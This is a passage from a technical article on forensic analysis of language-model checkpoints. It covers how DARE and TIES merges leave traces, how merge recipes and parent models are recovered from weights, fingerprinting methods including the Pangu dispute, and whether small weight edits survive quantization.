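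A DARE merge can look even more suspicious. If DARE drops 90% of the changes in each of two parents and then averages them, 81% of the weights stay at their base values. Where only one parent's change survives, it is five times its original size. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002. Five times 0.002 is 0.01, which is half a standard deviation in a tensor whose σ is 0.02.

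Neither pattern is always visible. With three parents and a density of 0.6, DARE drops all three changes for only 6.4% of weights, so the merge looks dense. Sparse changes can also have causes other than merging. For example, storing a fine-tune in bfloat16 rounds away many of its smallest changes, which can leave a large share of weights equal to the base.

Other recipes leave other patterns. Arcee's list includes DELLA, which is more likely to keep large changes than small ones, and Model Breadcrumbs, which removes both the smallest and the largest. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that dropping changes at random is sufficient to preserve a model's performance but not necessary. Several kinds of editing could therefore produce a merge that works normally, and you can't tell from its benchmark scores which one its maker used. Poor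 scores aren't a sign of tampering, since they can also result from the choice of merge method. When Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model, Meditron-7B, with Llama 2's chat model, accuracy on the medical exam benchmark MedMCQA ranged from 27.6% with DARE and TIES combined to 36.9% with slerp.

Merging can also produce odd rows in the embedding table. Fine-tuners often add tokens, such as markers for the start of a chat message. When a mergekit user combines the vocabularies and only one model has a token, mergekit by default copies that token's embedding to all the other models before merging. In a linear merge, the resulting row is identical to the one in the original model, while the surrounding rows are blends. An examiner should therefore check the tokenizers before treating such a row as an edit.

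### The noise that DARE adds

DARE preserves each change on average. If the original change is δ, the new one is $\delta/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise, so its mean is

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = \delta.$$

Yu and colleagues use this to explain why a thinned model still works. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of weights multiplied by inputs, and its expected value does not change. After they removed 90% of the changes from a 7-billion-weight math model, its internal activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original's. Without the rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68.

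Individual weights do change, though. The mean square of the new change is $(1-p)\cdot\delta^2/(1-p)^2 = \delta^2/(1-p)$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

$$\frac{\delta^2}{1-p} - \delta^2 = \delta^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The typical size of the noise is therefore $|\delta|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If DARE drops each weight's change independently, the noise across all weights has a typical length of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times the length of the task vector.

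| Density | Dropped | Survivors multiplied by | Noise relative to the task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10 | 3.0 |

At a density of 0.6, a common setting, DARE adds noise about 0.8 times as large as the weight changes from fine-tuning. An examiner who compares the merge with the correct weighted average of its parents will therefore find a large difference even if nobody has edited the merged checkpoint.

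The noise is random, but it can take only a few values at each weight, which may allow a stricter test. DARE either dropped each change in the table or kept it at a known size, so the only possible results for weight 1 are 0, +0.6, +1.2 and +1.8. A result of +1.5 could not have come from this recipe. With three parents there are eight possible values per weight. If DARE is combined with TIES, the sign election only removes contributions, so it adds no new values unless the software rescales the rest. An examiner who knows the parents, mixture weights and densities could check every weight this way. The check would be much weaker for light fine-tunes, because rounding to bfloat16 makes close values hard to tell apart. Nobody seems to have tried it on real merges.

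DARE also depends on choosing the right base model. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens. Most of WizardCoder's parameters differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the base and dropped only 10% of the differences, the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.4 to 0. A badly broken DARE merge may therefore result from an honest mistake about which model a checkpoint was fine-tuned from.

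### Fitting the recipe

Merge decomposition estimates the mixture weights by finding the combination of candidate parents that best reproduces the suspect file. If $y$ holds the suspect's weights and $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ hold the same weights in the candidates, the fit looks for numbers that minimize the length of

$$y - (\alpha_0 x_0 + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \dots).$$

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples about half a million weights for each type of tensor, at the same positions in every model, so it doesn't need complete files.

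The recipe is hard to recover because each candidate parent is the base model plus a small task vector, so the parents all point in nearly the same direction. If two parents have a cosine similarity of 0.99, a 60/40 mixture and a 90/10 mixture of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with each other. Almost any recipe therefore reproduces the suspect model well by cosine similarity. Bin Adil and Aamir found that an unconstrained fit on the raw weights returned noise.

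They solved this by requiring the mixture weights to add up to 1. Let $x_0$ be the base model. The constraint means that $\alpha_0 = 1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. Substituting this and moving the base to the left gives

$$y - x_0 \approx \alpha_1 (x_1 - x_0) + \alpha_2 (x_2 - x_0).$$

The base has dropped out of both sides. On the left is the suspect's change from the base, and on the right are the parents' task vectors. Unlike the raw weights, task vectors from separate training runs usually point in nearly unrelated directions, so the fit can tell them apart. (The raw weights contain the same information, but it lies in tiny differences between large, similar vectors, where numerical errors easily swamp it.)

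When the task vectors are unrelated, each mixture weight is simply the overlap between the suspect's change and that parent's task vector:

$$\alpha_i \approx \frac{\langle y - x_0,\, \tau_i\rangle}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert^2}.$$

In the six-weight example, the two task vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.08. Fitting the averaged column gives exactly 0.5 and 0.5. Fitting the DARE column gives 1.11 and 0.52, because six weights are too few to average out the noise. With half a million weights, the random error from dropping half the changes should shrink to around 0.001.

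### What is left after the fit

The residual is the part of the suspect checkpoint that no mixture of the candidate parents can reproduce. If the checkpoint is only a linear merge of those parents, the residual should be little more than rounding error from the 16-bit format. DARE noise, TIES trimming, fine-tuning after the merge, a parent missing from the candidates and deliberate edits all add to it.

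Bin Adil and Aamir measure the evidence for a merge by the gain, which is the fraction of the residual that disappears when the fit can use several parents instead of only the best one. The gain is near 1 for an exact merge, around 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned, and around 0.25 for an "impostor", an unmerged sibling of one of the candidates. The tool reports a merge only when the gain is at least 0.30.

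They attribute the impostor's 0.25 to chance, since an irrelevant second parent always removes a little of the residual. But with half a million weights, chance alone could remove almost nothing. Geometry is a better explanation. Suppose three fine-tunes of one base have unrelated task vectors of equal length. The distance from one to another is then 1.41 times that length. The distance to the average of the other two is only 1.22 times, because averaging unrelated changes moves the result back toward the base. The second parent has reduced the residual by 13% although it contributed nothing to the suspect. If the fit can also put weight on the base itself, the reduction can reach 29%. A threshold of 0.30 lies just above this, which suggests that lowering it to catch more merges would quickly cause false reports. (This calculation and those below measure a residual by its length.)

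A published recipe allows a stricter test than fitting, because an examiner can run the merge again and subtract the result from the checkpoint's weights. Linear merging, task arithmetic, slerp and TIES involve no random choices, so the difference should be close to zero if the recipe is correct. To repeat a DARE merge, the examiner also needs the random seed and software that uses it in the same way.

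### Three tests against known models

In July 2026 Bin Adil and Aamir tried the decomposition on three 7-billion-weight models, all descended from Mistral-7B.

The first was NeuralPipe-7B, a slerp merge of two Mistral fine-tunes. The recipe on Hugging Face's *NeuralPipe-7B* page varies the mixture with depth. For the attention tensors, the second parent's share starts at 0 in the first layer, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 at evenly spaced points, and reaches 1 in the last layer. For the feed-forward tensors, the two parents' shares are swapped. All other tensors are a 50/50 blend.

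The tool reported a merge. Combining the parents removed 78% of the residual that the best single parent left. Fitting each layer separately then recovered most of the published curves. The correlation between fitted and published shares was 0.999 for attention, with a largest error of 0.048, and 0.970 for the feed-forward tensors. The only visible error in the feed-forward curve was in the first layer, where the two parents are nearly identical. Any mixture gives almost the same weights there, so no method could determine the shares.

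The whole-model fit gave 0.644 and 0.356, which is misleading. The two published curves add up to 1 at every depth, so each parent contributes one half on average. The pooled fit presumably leans toward the layers where the parents differ most, because those layers dominate the squared error. An examiner comparing 0.644 with the stated average of 0.5 could wrongly conclude that the publisher had misdescribed the merge. Fitting each layer separately avoids this problem. The tool also flagged a disagreement between its results for the matrices and the normalization vectors, which is explained by the recipe's use of a 50/50 blend for the normalization vectors, among other tensors.

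Monarch-7B was harder. It combines three models using DARE with TIES's sign election, and the tool recovered its mixture weights closely:

| Parent | Published weight | Fitted weight | Published density |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0 | 0.36 | 0.371 | 0.65 |
| NeuBeagle-7B | 0.34 | 0.347 | 0.6 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B | 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0 | −0.01 | none |

The largest error was 0.011, but the gain was only 0.219, so the tool classified the result as ambiguous. Bin Adil and Aamir attribute this to the noise from DARE. They calculate that noise using a density of 0.6 throughout, although Hugging Face's *Monarch-7B* page lists 0.65 for the first parent. Using 0.65 makes only a minor difference, lowering that parent's noise from 0.82 to 0.73 of its task vector.

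A rough calculation supports their explanation. Two of the three task vectors have a correlation of 0.987. If the third is unrelated to them, equally long and weighted 0.30, and we ignore the sign election, noise alone leaves a residual of 0.45 times the length of a task vector, even with the correct recipe. The best single parent leaves 0.62, so the correct recipe can remove only about 27% of that residual. This is below the threshold and not far from the measured 22%.

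The tool got the recipe right but could not confirm that the model was a merge, so an "ambiguous" result isn't a sign of tampering. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest improving the test by checking whether the residuals correlate, weight by weight, with the parents' own changes. DARE's residuals should, whereas changes from later fine-tuning should not.

The last model, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a descendant of Monarch. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a weight of 1.000 and the decoys about 0, with almost no gain from using more than one parent. The tool correctly reported a single parent. When the candidates included Monarch's parents but not Monarch, the fit spread the weight among them and gave one of them 0.44. The tool still did not report a merge, but the fitted weights no longer matched anything the model's makers had done.

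Bin Adil and Aamir call Monarch the immediate ancestor of AlphaMonarch, but Hugging Face's *AlphaMonarch-7B* page describes the model as a fine-tune of NeuralMonarch-7B. The *NeuralMonarch-7B* page, in turn, describes that model as a fine-tune of Monarch. The developer made both fine-tunes with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. AlphaMonarch is therefore two rounds of training away from Monarch, to which the fit gave a weight of 1.000.

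The fit can still be sound, because training that moves the weights in a new direction increases the residual without changing the mixture weight. But a mixture weight of 1.000 doesn't mean the model is identical to Monarch, and someone who checks only that number could also miss an edit to the model.

### Where the fit goes wrong

A missing parent distorts the estimated recipe if that parent resembles a listed candidate. Suppose a merge takes half of A and half of B, but the examiner lists only A and the base. If the two task vectors are unrelated, the fit correctly gives A a weight of 0.5 and the base the other 0.5. Half of B's task vector remains in the residual, where it could look like an unexplained edit. If the task vectors have equal lengths and a correlation of 0.3, A's weight rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, because the fit attributes to A the part of B's task vector that overlaps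 with A's. A large residual is therefore a reason to look for more candidates before suspecting the publisher.

When two parents are similar, it is harder to estimate how the weight was split between them. At the 0.987 correlation that Bin Adil and Aamir found in Monarch, random errors in the split are about six times as large as for unrelated parents. The two parents' combined share can still be estimated accurately. Moving a tenth of the mixture from one to the other changes the merge by only 1.6% of a task vector, so the exact split matters little to the finished model, though it matters a lot if two developers are arguing over credit. The tool prints a warning when the correlation exceeds 0.95.

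Plain TIES merges are also likely to bias the fitted weights, because TIES always removes the small changes and often passes on the large ones at full size. In the six-weight example, where the two parents have equal roles, fitting the TIES column gives weights of 0.36 and 1.12. Bin Adil and Aamir expect the departures from linearity in both TIES and DARE to appear in the residual without biasing the fitted weights, but that follows only for DARE, which preserves each change on average.

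The bias in that tiny example should persist in a full-sized model. If two parents have unrelated task vectors whose values follow a bell curve, and the merge uses Yadav and colleagues' default settings, the fit should give each parent a weight of about 0.6 and the base about −0.2. The residual would be nearly two thirds as long as the merged change, and the gain would be about 0.3, right at the tool's threshold. Real task vectors probably contain more very large changes than a bell curve does, which would alter these figures. None of the three tests used plain TIES, so rerunning a plain TIES merge with several settings and comparing the results would be safer than trusting the fitted weights.

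A negative weight can be deliberate, since mergekit users sometimes subtract a task vector to remove a behavior. It can also mean that the examiner has mistaken a parent for the merge. If $W$ is a 50/50 merge of $W_1$ and $W_2$, then $W_1 = 2W - W_2$, so fitting $W_1$ as a merge of $W$ and $W_2$ produces a perfect fit with weights of 2 and −1. Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 are a good reason to repeat the fit with a different checkpoint as the merge.

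Some other methods can't show which checkpoint descends from which. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) scores each pair of checkpoints for shared ancestry, and the score is the same whichever model comes first. It treats a linear merge as partly descended from each parent. Stemma, a research prototype, tries to infer both the order of descent and the mixing ratios, and allows only non-negative mixing weights.

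### Edits inherited from a parent

If the residual is small, the suspect checkpoint is close to a faithful merge of the files that the examiner used as parents, but those files may still contain edits. If someone has added a change $e$ to parent A, the suspect checkpoint and the examiner's reconstruction both contain $\alpha_A e$, because both were made from the edited parent. The two terms cancel, so the residual is as small as it would be without the edit.

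The examiner therefore has to compare each parent with the base model, and with its developer's own release if the merge used somebody else's copy. This is more work than checking the merge alone, and it can continue for several generations if the parents are merges too. It is also more sensitive, because merging shrinks an edit. Suppose somebody raised one weight in Monarch's first parent by 0.010. How much of that reaches the merge depends on the method:

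| Method | Change that reaches the merged model |
|---|---|
| Linear, parent's weight 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| DARE, weight 0.36 and density 0.65 | 0.0055 with probability 65%, otherwise 0 |
| TIES, if trimming removes the change | 0 |
| TIES, if no other parent's change survives at that weight | 0.010 |

The DARE row does not include sign election, and the TIES rows use Yadav and colleagues' version with λ = 1. A further 50/50 merge with a model that lacks the edit would halve the linear result to 0.0018. The change in the edited parent is still 0.010, nearly three times its size after the first merge and more than five times its size after the second.

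Linear merging shrinks an edit spread across a whole matrix in the same way, reducing all its singular values to 36% of their original size without changing its pattern. DARE preserves that weakened pattern on average but adds noise, which makes the edit harder to find in the merge than in the parent. The edit's effect on the model's behavior may not shrink in proportion, so a small weight difference in the merge doesn't mean the edit is harmless.

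## Identifying the parent model through quantization and merging

An examiner must identify the base model of a quantized copy, or the parents of a merge, before comparing them. The download page may name no model or the wrong one, so the examiner often has only the weights to work from. The weights can help because each training run produces its own arrangement of millions of them, and neither rounding nor averaging removes much of that arrangement.

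### Comparing a sample of weights

modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, compares an unknown file with a database of 37 base models without downloading the whole file. For each matrix, it hashes a fixed seed, the matrix's role (such as "attn.q") and its layer number to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. The choice doesn't depend on the weights' values or the tensor's name, so the tool samples any two models of the same shape at identical positions. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model.

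Decoding a weight in a GGUF file requires its block's scales, so the tool fetches whole superblocks. In a Q4_K tensor, each superblock holds 256 weights in 144 bytes. For example, a sample of weights 1,000 to 17,383, counting from 0, lies in superblocks 3 to 67. The tool fetches those 65 superblocks, which take up 9,360 bytes, dequantizes them with llama.cpp's own code and drops the surplus weights at each end. It also reverses the row permutation in the query and key matrices.

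For the 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, the tool needed only 149 MB of the file to compute cosines of 0.998 with the parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model. Half a million unrelated pairs of weights would give a cosine of around 0.001 by chance, so 0.003 is practically zero. The gap would remain wide even with much coarser rounding. If the rounding errors were half as large as the weights, the copy's cosine with its parent would still be about 0.9.

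The tool combines the cosine with three other signals. The last column of this table is an estimate based on the typical Q4_K error of 0.078σ.

| Signal | What the tool compares | Effect of rounding to Q4_K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity | Cosine between sampled weights | Falls to about 0.997 |
| Spread by layer | Standard deviation of each type of matrix, as a curve from the first layer to the last | Each point moves by about 0.3% |
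| One-dimensional vectors | Normalization weights and biases | None |
| Singular values | The 32 largest, in every fourth layer | Very small |

A logistic formula turns the four signals into a probability that the file descends from the candidate. The tool reports a parent at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but inconclusive. When it can't compute a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, which biases the result toward "unrelated".

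Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool against eight candidate parents, using models whose developers document their parentage. The scored part of the test had 13 true pairs and 107 false ones. Every true pair scored at least 0.943, and no false pair scored above 0.660. The tool ranked the right parent first in all 13 cases.

None of the 13 models was quantized, so this perfect result is little evidence of how well the tool handles quantized files. The test's only quantized copy, a GPTQ file, was outside the scored set, but the tool still ranked its true parent first using the signals it could compute. SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48, was also outside the scored set. The tool found no match for this model because it can't yet align models of different depths.

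The sample is also small. Zero errors in 107 false pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.8% (at 95% confidence, if the pairs were independent), and zero misses in 13 is compatible with a miss rate of about 20%. Even a 1% error rate would matter in practice, because checking a file against 37 unrelated base models would then produce at least one false match 31% of the time, if errors were independent.

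The tool flags a likely merge only when candidates from two different families match, but most merges combine fine-tunes of a single base. It placed AlphaMonarch-7B, the benchmark's only descendant of a merge, in the Mistral family but did not determine its parent. A scan like this can find the common base, and merge decomposition can then test whether particular fine-tunes are parents.

### When a quantized copy looks like a fine-tune

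Rounding a model to Q4_K and fine-tuning it enough to change its weights by 7.8% both give a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with the base model's weights, so no cutoff on that measure can separate them. This is why Bin Adil and Aamir's tool mislabels 4-bit copies as fine-tunes.

The tool misclassified Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, as a re-encoding because it checks for re-encodings before it checks for fine-tunes. It labels a checkpoint a re-encoding if the cosine is above 0.999 and the format has changed. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that they need a test based on the weight differences.

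The ambiguity matters most when the candidates include both a base and its fine-tunes. Suppose an examiner has to decide whether a Q4_K file came from Nous-Hermes or from Llama 2. If it came from Nous-Hermes, its cosine should be about 0.99696 with Nous-Hermes and 0.99676 with Llama 2. Either number alone would fit a plain quantized copy, but the difference between them points to Nous-Hermes. With half a million sampled weights, chance would shift that difference by only about 0.000002, a hundredth of its size. The examiner should therefore compare the raw cosines. modelDNA's probabilities are less useful because the tool declares a tie when two related candidates are within 0.03 of each other.

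If Nous-Hermes isn't among the candidates, the half-step check for Q4_K can still help distinguish it from a quantized copy of Llama 2. The fine-tune moved a typical weight by about 0.02σ, and the quantization step is about 0.27σ. Around 6% of the stored weights should therefore lie more than half a step from Llama 2's, compared with almost none in a quantized copy of Llama 2.

### Removing what all trained models share

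Models can be similar without sharing an ancestor. Language models consist mainly of residual blocks, which compute a correction and add it to their input. In a feed-forward block, a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the input and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ shrinks the result back to the original width $d$. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two, ignoring the nonlinear step between them, to get a $d \times d$ matrix $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Training tends to concentrate part of $M$ along its diagonal, even in unrelated models.

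Their "centered residual signature" removes that shared part by subtracting the average diagonal entry from the diagonal:

$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d} I, \qquad \phi = \frac{R}{\lVert R \rVert_F}.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the average cosine between the signatures of matched blocks in the two models.

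For example, two unrelated models might have these products:

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine is 0.88, almost entirely because both have large negative diagonals. The average diagonal entries are −0.4 and −0.5. Subtracting them leaves

$$R_A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

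whose cosine is 0. The effect is much smaller in real models, which have far more entries off the diagonal. In Thakur and Khoury's language-model test, centering reduced the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

That test used GPT-2-style models with only 30 million weights, which Thakur and Khoury trained on simple children's stories. The score separated all 21 related pairs from all 24 unrelated ones:

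| Relationship | Pairs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | not given |
| Merged with a LoRA adapter | 3 | 0.996 | not given |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | not given |
| Pruned (30–70% of weights set to zero) | 9 | 0.855 | not given |
| Unrelated, or trained only to imitate the other's outputs | 24 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The perfect separation is easy to overinterpret. Plain weight cosine and the uncentered products also achieved it, and the 45 pairs come from only three test models and their relatives. The quantization was uniform rounding to 256 or 64 levels, which is milder than any 4-bit format. Thakur and Khoury also tested 16 levels, but on tiny networks that aren't language models, where quantized copies scored at least 0.97.

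Q4_K should not be a serious obstacle either. If each matrix has an independent 7.8% error, their product has an error of about 11%, which would lower the score only to around 0.99. With AWQ, the examiner should first undo the scaling of the up matrix's columns against the normalization vector because, unlike the scaling between the up and down matrices, it does not cancel in the product.

The evidence from full-sized models comes from ten comparisons with Llama-2-7B. Its chat version scored 0.995 and the fine-tune Vicuna scored 0.996. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with nearly the same design all scored 0.0004 or less. The method counts a pair as related if it scores higher than every known unrelated pair. With $n$ unrelated pairs, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.125 for the seven here. The gap between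 0.0004 and 0.336 is much stronger evidence than that p-value suggests, but estimating an error rate from it would require more independent models.

The signature's main advantage is that reordering a model's hidden units barely affects it. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in the feed-forward layers of four public fine-tunes, which leaves a model's behavior unchanged. The signature score changed by less than 0.0000001, while plain cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

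For linear merges, the score rises with the ancestor's share of the mixture. However, the tests mixed small networks with independently trained ones. In a typical merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the base and both parents would probably all score close to 1, so the score would show that the merge belongs to the Mistral family but not which fine-tunes were merged.

### Spectral fingerprints

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use singular values in two ways. Their "Trace" score tracks how the matrices' Frobenius norm, which depends only on their singular values, changes from layer to layer. It correlates the resulting curves for two models and averages over the types of matrix. "Subspace alignment" compares the 256 strongest output directions of each matrix in both models, ignoring the sizes of the singular values. It measures how well the two sets of directions line up,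 using the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst layers.

| Compared with its base model | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 1.000 | 0.357 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the developer's fine-tune) | 0.998 | 0.823 |
| Three reasoning fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B | 0.997–0.999 | 0.356–0.360 |
| Slerp merge of two Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tunes | 1.000 | 0.965 |

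Trace works well for identifying a model's family. Every pair with a common base scored at least 0.997, while models from different developers scored 0.62 or less. Separately trained models of different sizes from the same series reached 0.930. Rounding hardly changes a matrix's norm, which is consistent with the 4-bit copy's score of 1.000. But the merge also scored 1.000 against its base and both parents, so Trace can't distinguish between them.

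Subspace alignment is more sensitive, but it does not separate the effects of rounding from those of training. By this measure, the 4-bit copy is much further from Qwen2.5-7B than the developer's own fine-tune is, and its score is almost the same as those of the Qwen3-14B fine-tunes against their base. The cutoff at 256 directions is a likely cause. If the 256th and 257th directions are almost equally strong, a small rounding error can swap or mix them, and the score is designed to pick out the worst-aligned directions. A low score for a quantized file is therefore weak evidence of fine-tuning, unless a copy of the base model in the same format, with no fine-tuning, scores much higher.

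### The Pangu dispute and the missing background

The dispute over whether Huawei built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B shows how hard it is to interpret a similarity score without a null distribution (the scores that the same test gives to unrelated models). A group calling itself HonestAGI made the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the standard deviation of each attention matrix, layer by layer, and correlated the two models' curves. The correlations were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for the output matrices, averaging 0.927.

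According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Huawei issued its denial a day after the paper appeared on GitHub. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). As zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the technology news site TMTPost, some commenters objected that standard deviations aren't enough to show that two models are similar.

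The objection has some merit, because a model has only a few dozen layers and neighboring layers tend to be alike. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in one model and 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07 in another. The correlation between the two sets is 0.98 simply because the values rise from layer to layer in both models.

Yoon and colleagues' background comparison covered only twelve models. Most pairs scored well below 0.927, between 0.3 and 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Chen and colleagues later computed the same measure for 27 unrelated pairs, and five scored 0.927 or more. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.956.

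The two sets of numbers may not be on the same scale, since Chen and colleagues describe some of their scores as normalized to between 0 and 1. If they mapped correlations from the range −1 to 1 onto that scale, Pangu's 0.927 would become 0.964, higher than the scores of all 27 unrelated pairs. But it would be lower than the 0.984 for the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, which are separate models from one series. A shared design and training method can apparently produce a correlation this high without shared weights.

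*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that the measure detected 99.2% of related pairs on a public benchmark, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But Pangu's score falls between those typical of related and unrelated models. Known fine-tunes in Chen and colleagues' tests scored at least 0.997, but they had far less additional training than the 13 trillion tokens Huawei reported for Pangu. A fair comparison would need models known to derive from another model and to have had that much additional training, as well as unrelated models of similar design. The published correlations alone make the accusation plausible but don't prove it.

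Zhang and Goldstein, who list Pangu among models of unclear origin, calculate the null distribution mathematically instead of collecting unrelated models. They find the rotation that best turns one model's embedding table into the other's, using the tokens that both vocabularies contain. For unrelated models, this rotation should be random. For related ones, it should be close to a permutation, which merely reorders the columns (or leaves them in place). If $c$ is the sum of the rotation's entries at the positions picked out by the best-fitting permutation, and $n$ is the width of the embedding table, then the p-value is approximately at most

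$$n! \; e^{-c^2/2}.$$

The factor $n!$ corrects for choosing the best of all possible permutations. With $n = 896$, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the result can be significant only if $c$ exceeds about 102. Zhang and Goldstein discarded that model's embeddings and trained new ones for a different tokenizer, along with the rest of the model. After 1.6 billion tokens, $c$ was 94.5 and the result was not significant. After 3.3 billion, $c$ was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-4750}$.

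Rounding should barely affect this test. Adding random noise of 10% to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than typical Q4_K error, left $c$ at 99.998% of its maximum value. The test can't determine which of two related models came first, so an examiner still needs release dates or other records.

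## Whether a small edit can be seen under rounding error

Once an examiner knows a file's parent, the next step is to subtract the parent's weights. In a quantized file, the difference is mostly rounding error, which can hide a small change that somebody made before quantizing. Whether the change can still be detected depends more on how it is arranged across the weights than on its total size. Small changes to scattered weights mostly disappear, but even smaller ones can be detectable if they follow a single pattern across a whole matrix.

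### One edited weight

Suppose somebody adds a small amount δ to a weight and then quantizes it with a step of Δ. The stored code changes only if a rounding boundary lies between the old weight and the new one. The boundaries are a distance Δ apart. If the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between two of them, and |δ| is smaller than Δ, then

$$P(\text{the code changes}) = \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}.$$

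When the code does change, the stored weight moves by a whole step, however small the edit was.

In Q4_K, where the median step is 0.27σ, an edit of 0.002σ changes the code with a probability of 0.002/0.27, or about 0.7%. Otherwise the stored weight is exactly what it would have been without the edit. Finer formats preserve more edits:

| Format | Median step | Codes changed by an edit of 0.002σ | Codes changed by an edit of 0.02σ |
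|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27σ | 0.7% | 7% |
| Q5_K | 0.13σ | 1.5% | 15% |
| Q6_K | 0.06σ | 3% | 33% |
| Q8_0 | 0.019σ | 11% | all |

In the Llama-2-7B fine-tune that modelDNA misclassified as a re-encoding, a typical weight changed by about 0.02σ, so the last column gives a rough idea of how many codes a light fine-tune changes.

Rounding usually erases a small edit to a single weight. If many weights are edited, the average change survives, because each rounded weight moves by a full step Δ with probability |δ|/Δ, which gives an average move of |δ|. Rounding to Q4_K therefore affects edits of 0.002σ much as DARE affects a task vector, dropping 99.3% of the changes and making the rest 135 times larger.

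For example, suppose a row has 4,096 weights and the input's entries all have magnitude $a$. An edit moves each weight by 0.002σ, up or down, to match the sign of the corresponding input entry. At full precision, this raises the row's output by 4,096 × 0.002σ × $a$, or 8.2σ$a$. After quantization, only about 30 weights have different codes from those in an unedited copy, but each of these weights differs by 0.27σ. The output still rises by 8.2σ$a$ on average, give or take 1.5σ$a$. Ordinary rounding error typically shifts the output for such an input by 5σ$a$, so the edit still has a noticeable effect.

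The formula assumes that the weights have no particular relation to the rounding boundaries. It fails if the weights already equal storable values, as in a model that was dequantized and then edited. Requantizing that model with the same scales removes every edit smaller than half a step, so their average effect is lost too. Saving an edited bfloat16 model in bfloat16 again can also remove small edits. If σ is 0.02, an edit of 0.002σ is a third of the gap between bfloat16 numbers near 0.02.

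The formula also requires the scales to stay fixed. An edit to the largest or smallest weight in a sub-block can change the sub-block's scale, which moves the other 31 weights slightly.

In a Q4_K file, the half-step check can still detect the codes that changed. Each of these weights is now just over half a step from its value in the base model, and the excess is never larger than the edit. Here the excess is at most 0.002σ, or 0.7% of a step, so the check works only with precise arithmetic and almost no tolerance. Editing every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by 0.002σ would make about 124,000 weights fail. In an unedited file, only a few near-ties should fail, apart from weights outside the storable range. The check doesn't apply to GPTQ files without their calibration data, and it reveals little about what the edit does.

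### A pattern across a whole matrix

The difference between an edited, quantized weight matrix and its full-precision base is the edit plus the rounding error. If the rounding errors are independent, random-matrix theory predicts how large a pattern in the edit must be to stand out from them. The simplest pattern is a rank-one change, a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, work this out for very large matrices. For an $m \times n$ matrix of independent noise with standard deviation $s$, their result gives

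$$\text{largest noise singular value} \approx s(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}), \qquad \text{threshold} \approx s(mn)^{1/4}.$$

A rank-one change produces a separate singular value, larger than all those of the noise, if its own singular value is above the threshold. Below the threshold, it has almost no effect on the largest singular value of the change and noise combined. In a square matrix, the threshold is half the largest singular value of the noise. A change smaller than that largest value can still produce a separate singular value because it combines with noise in the same direction.

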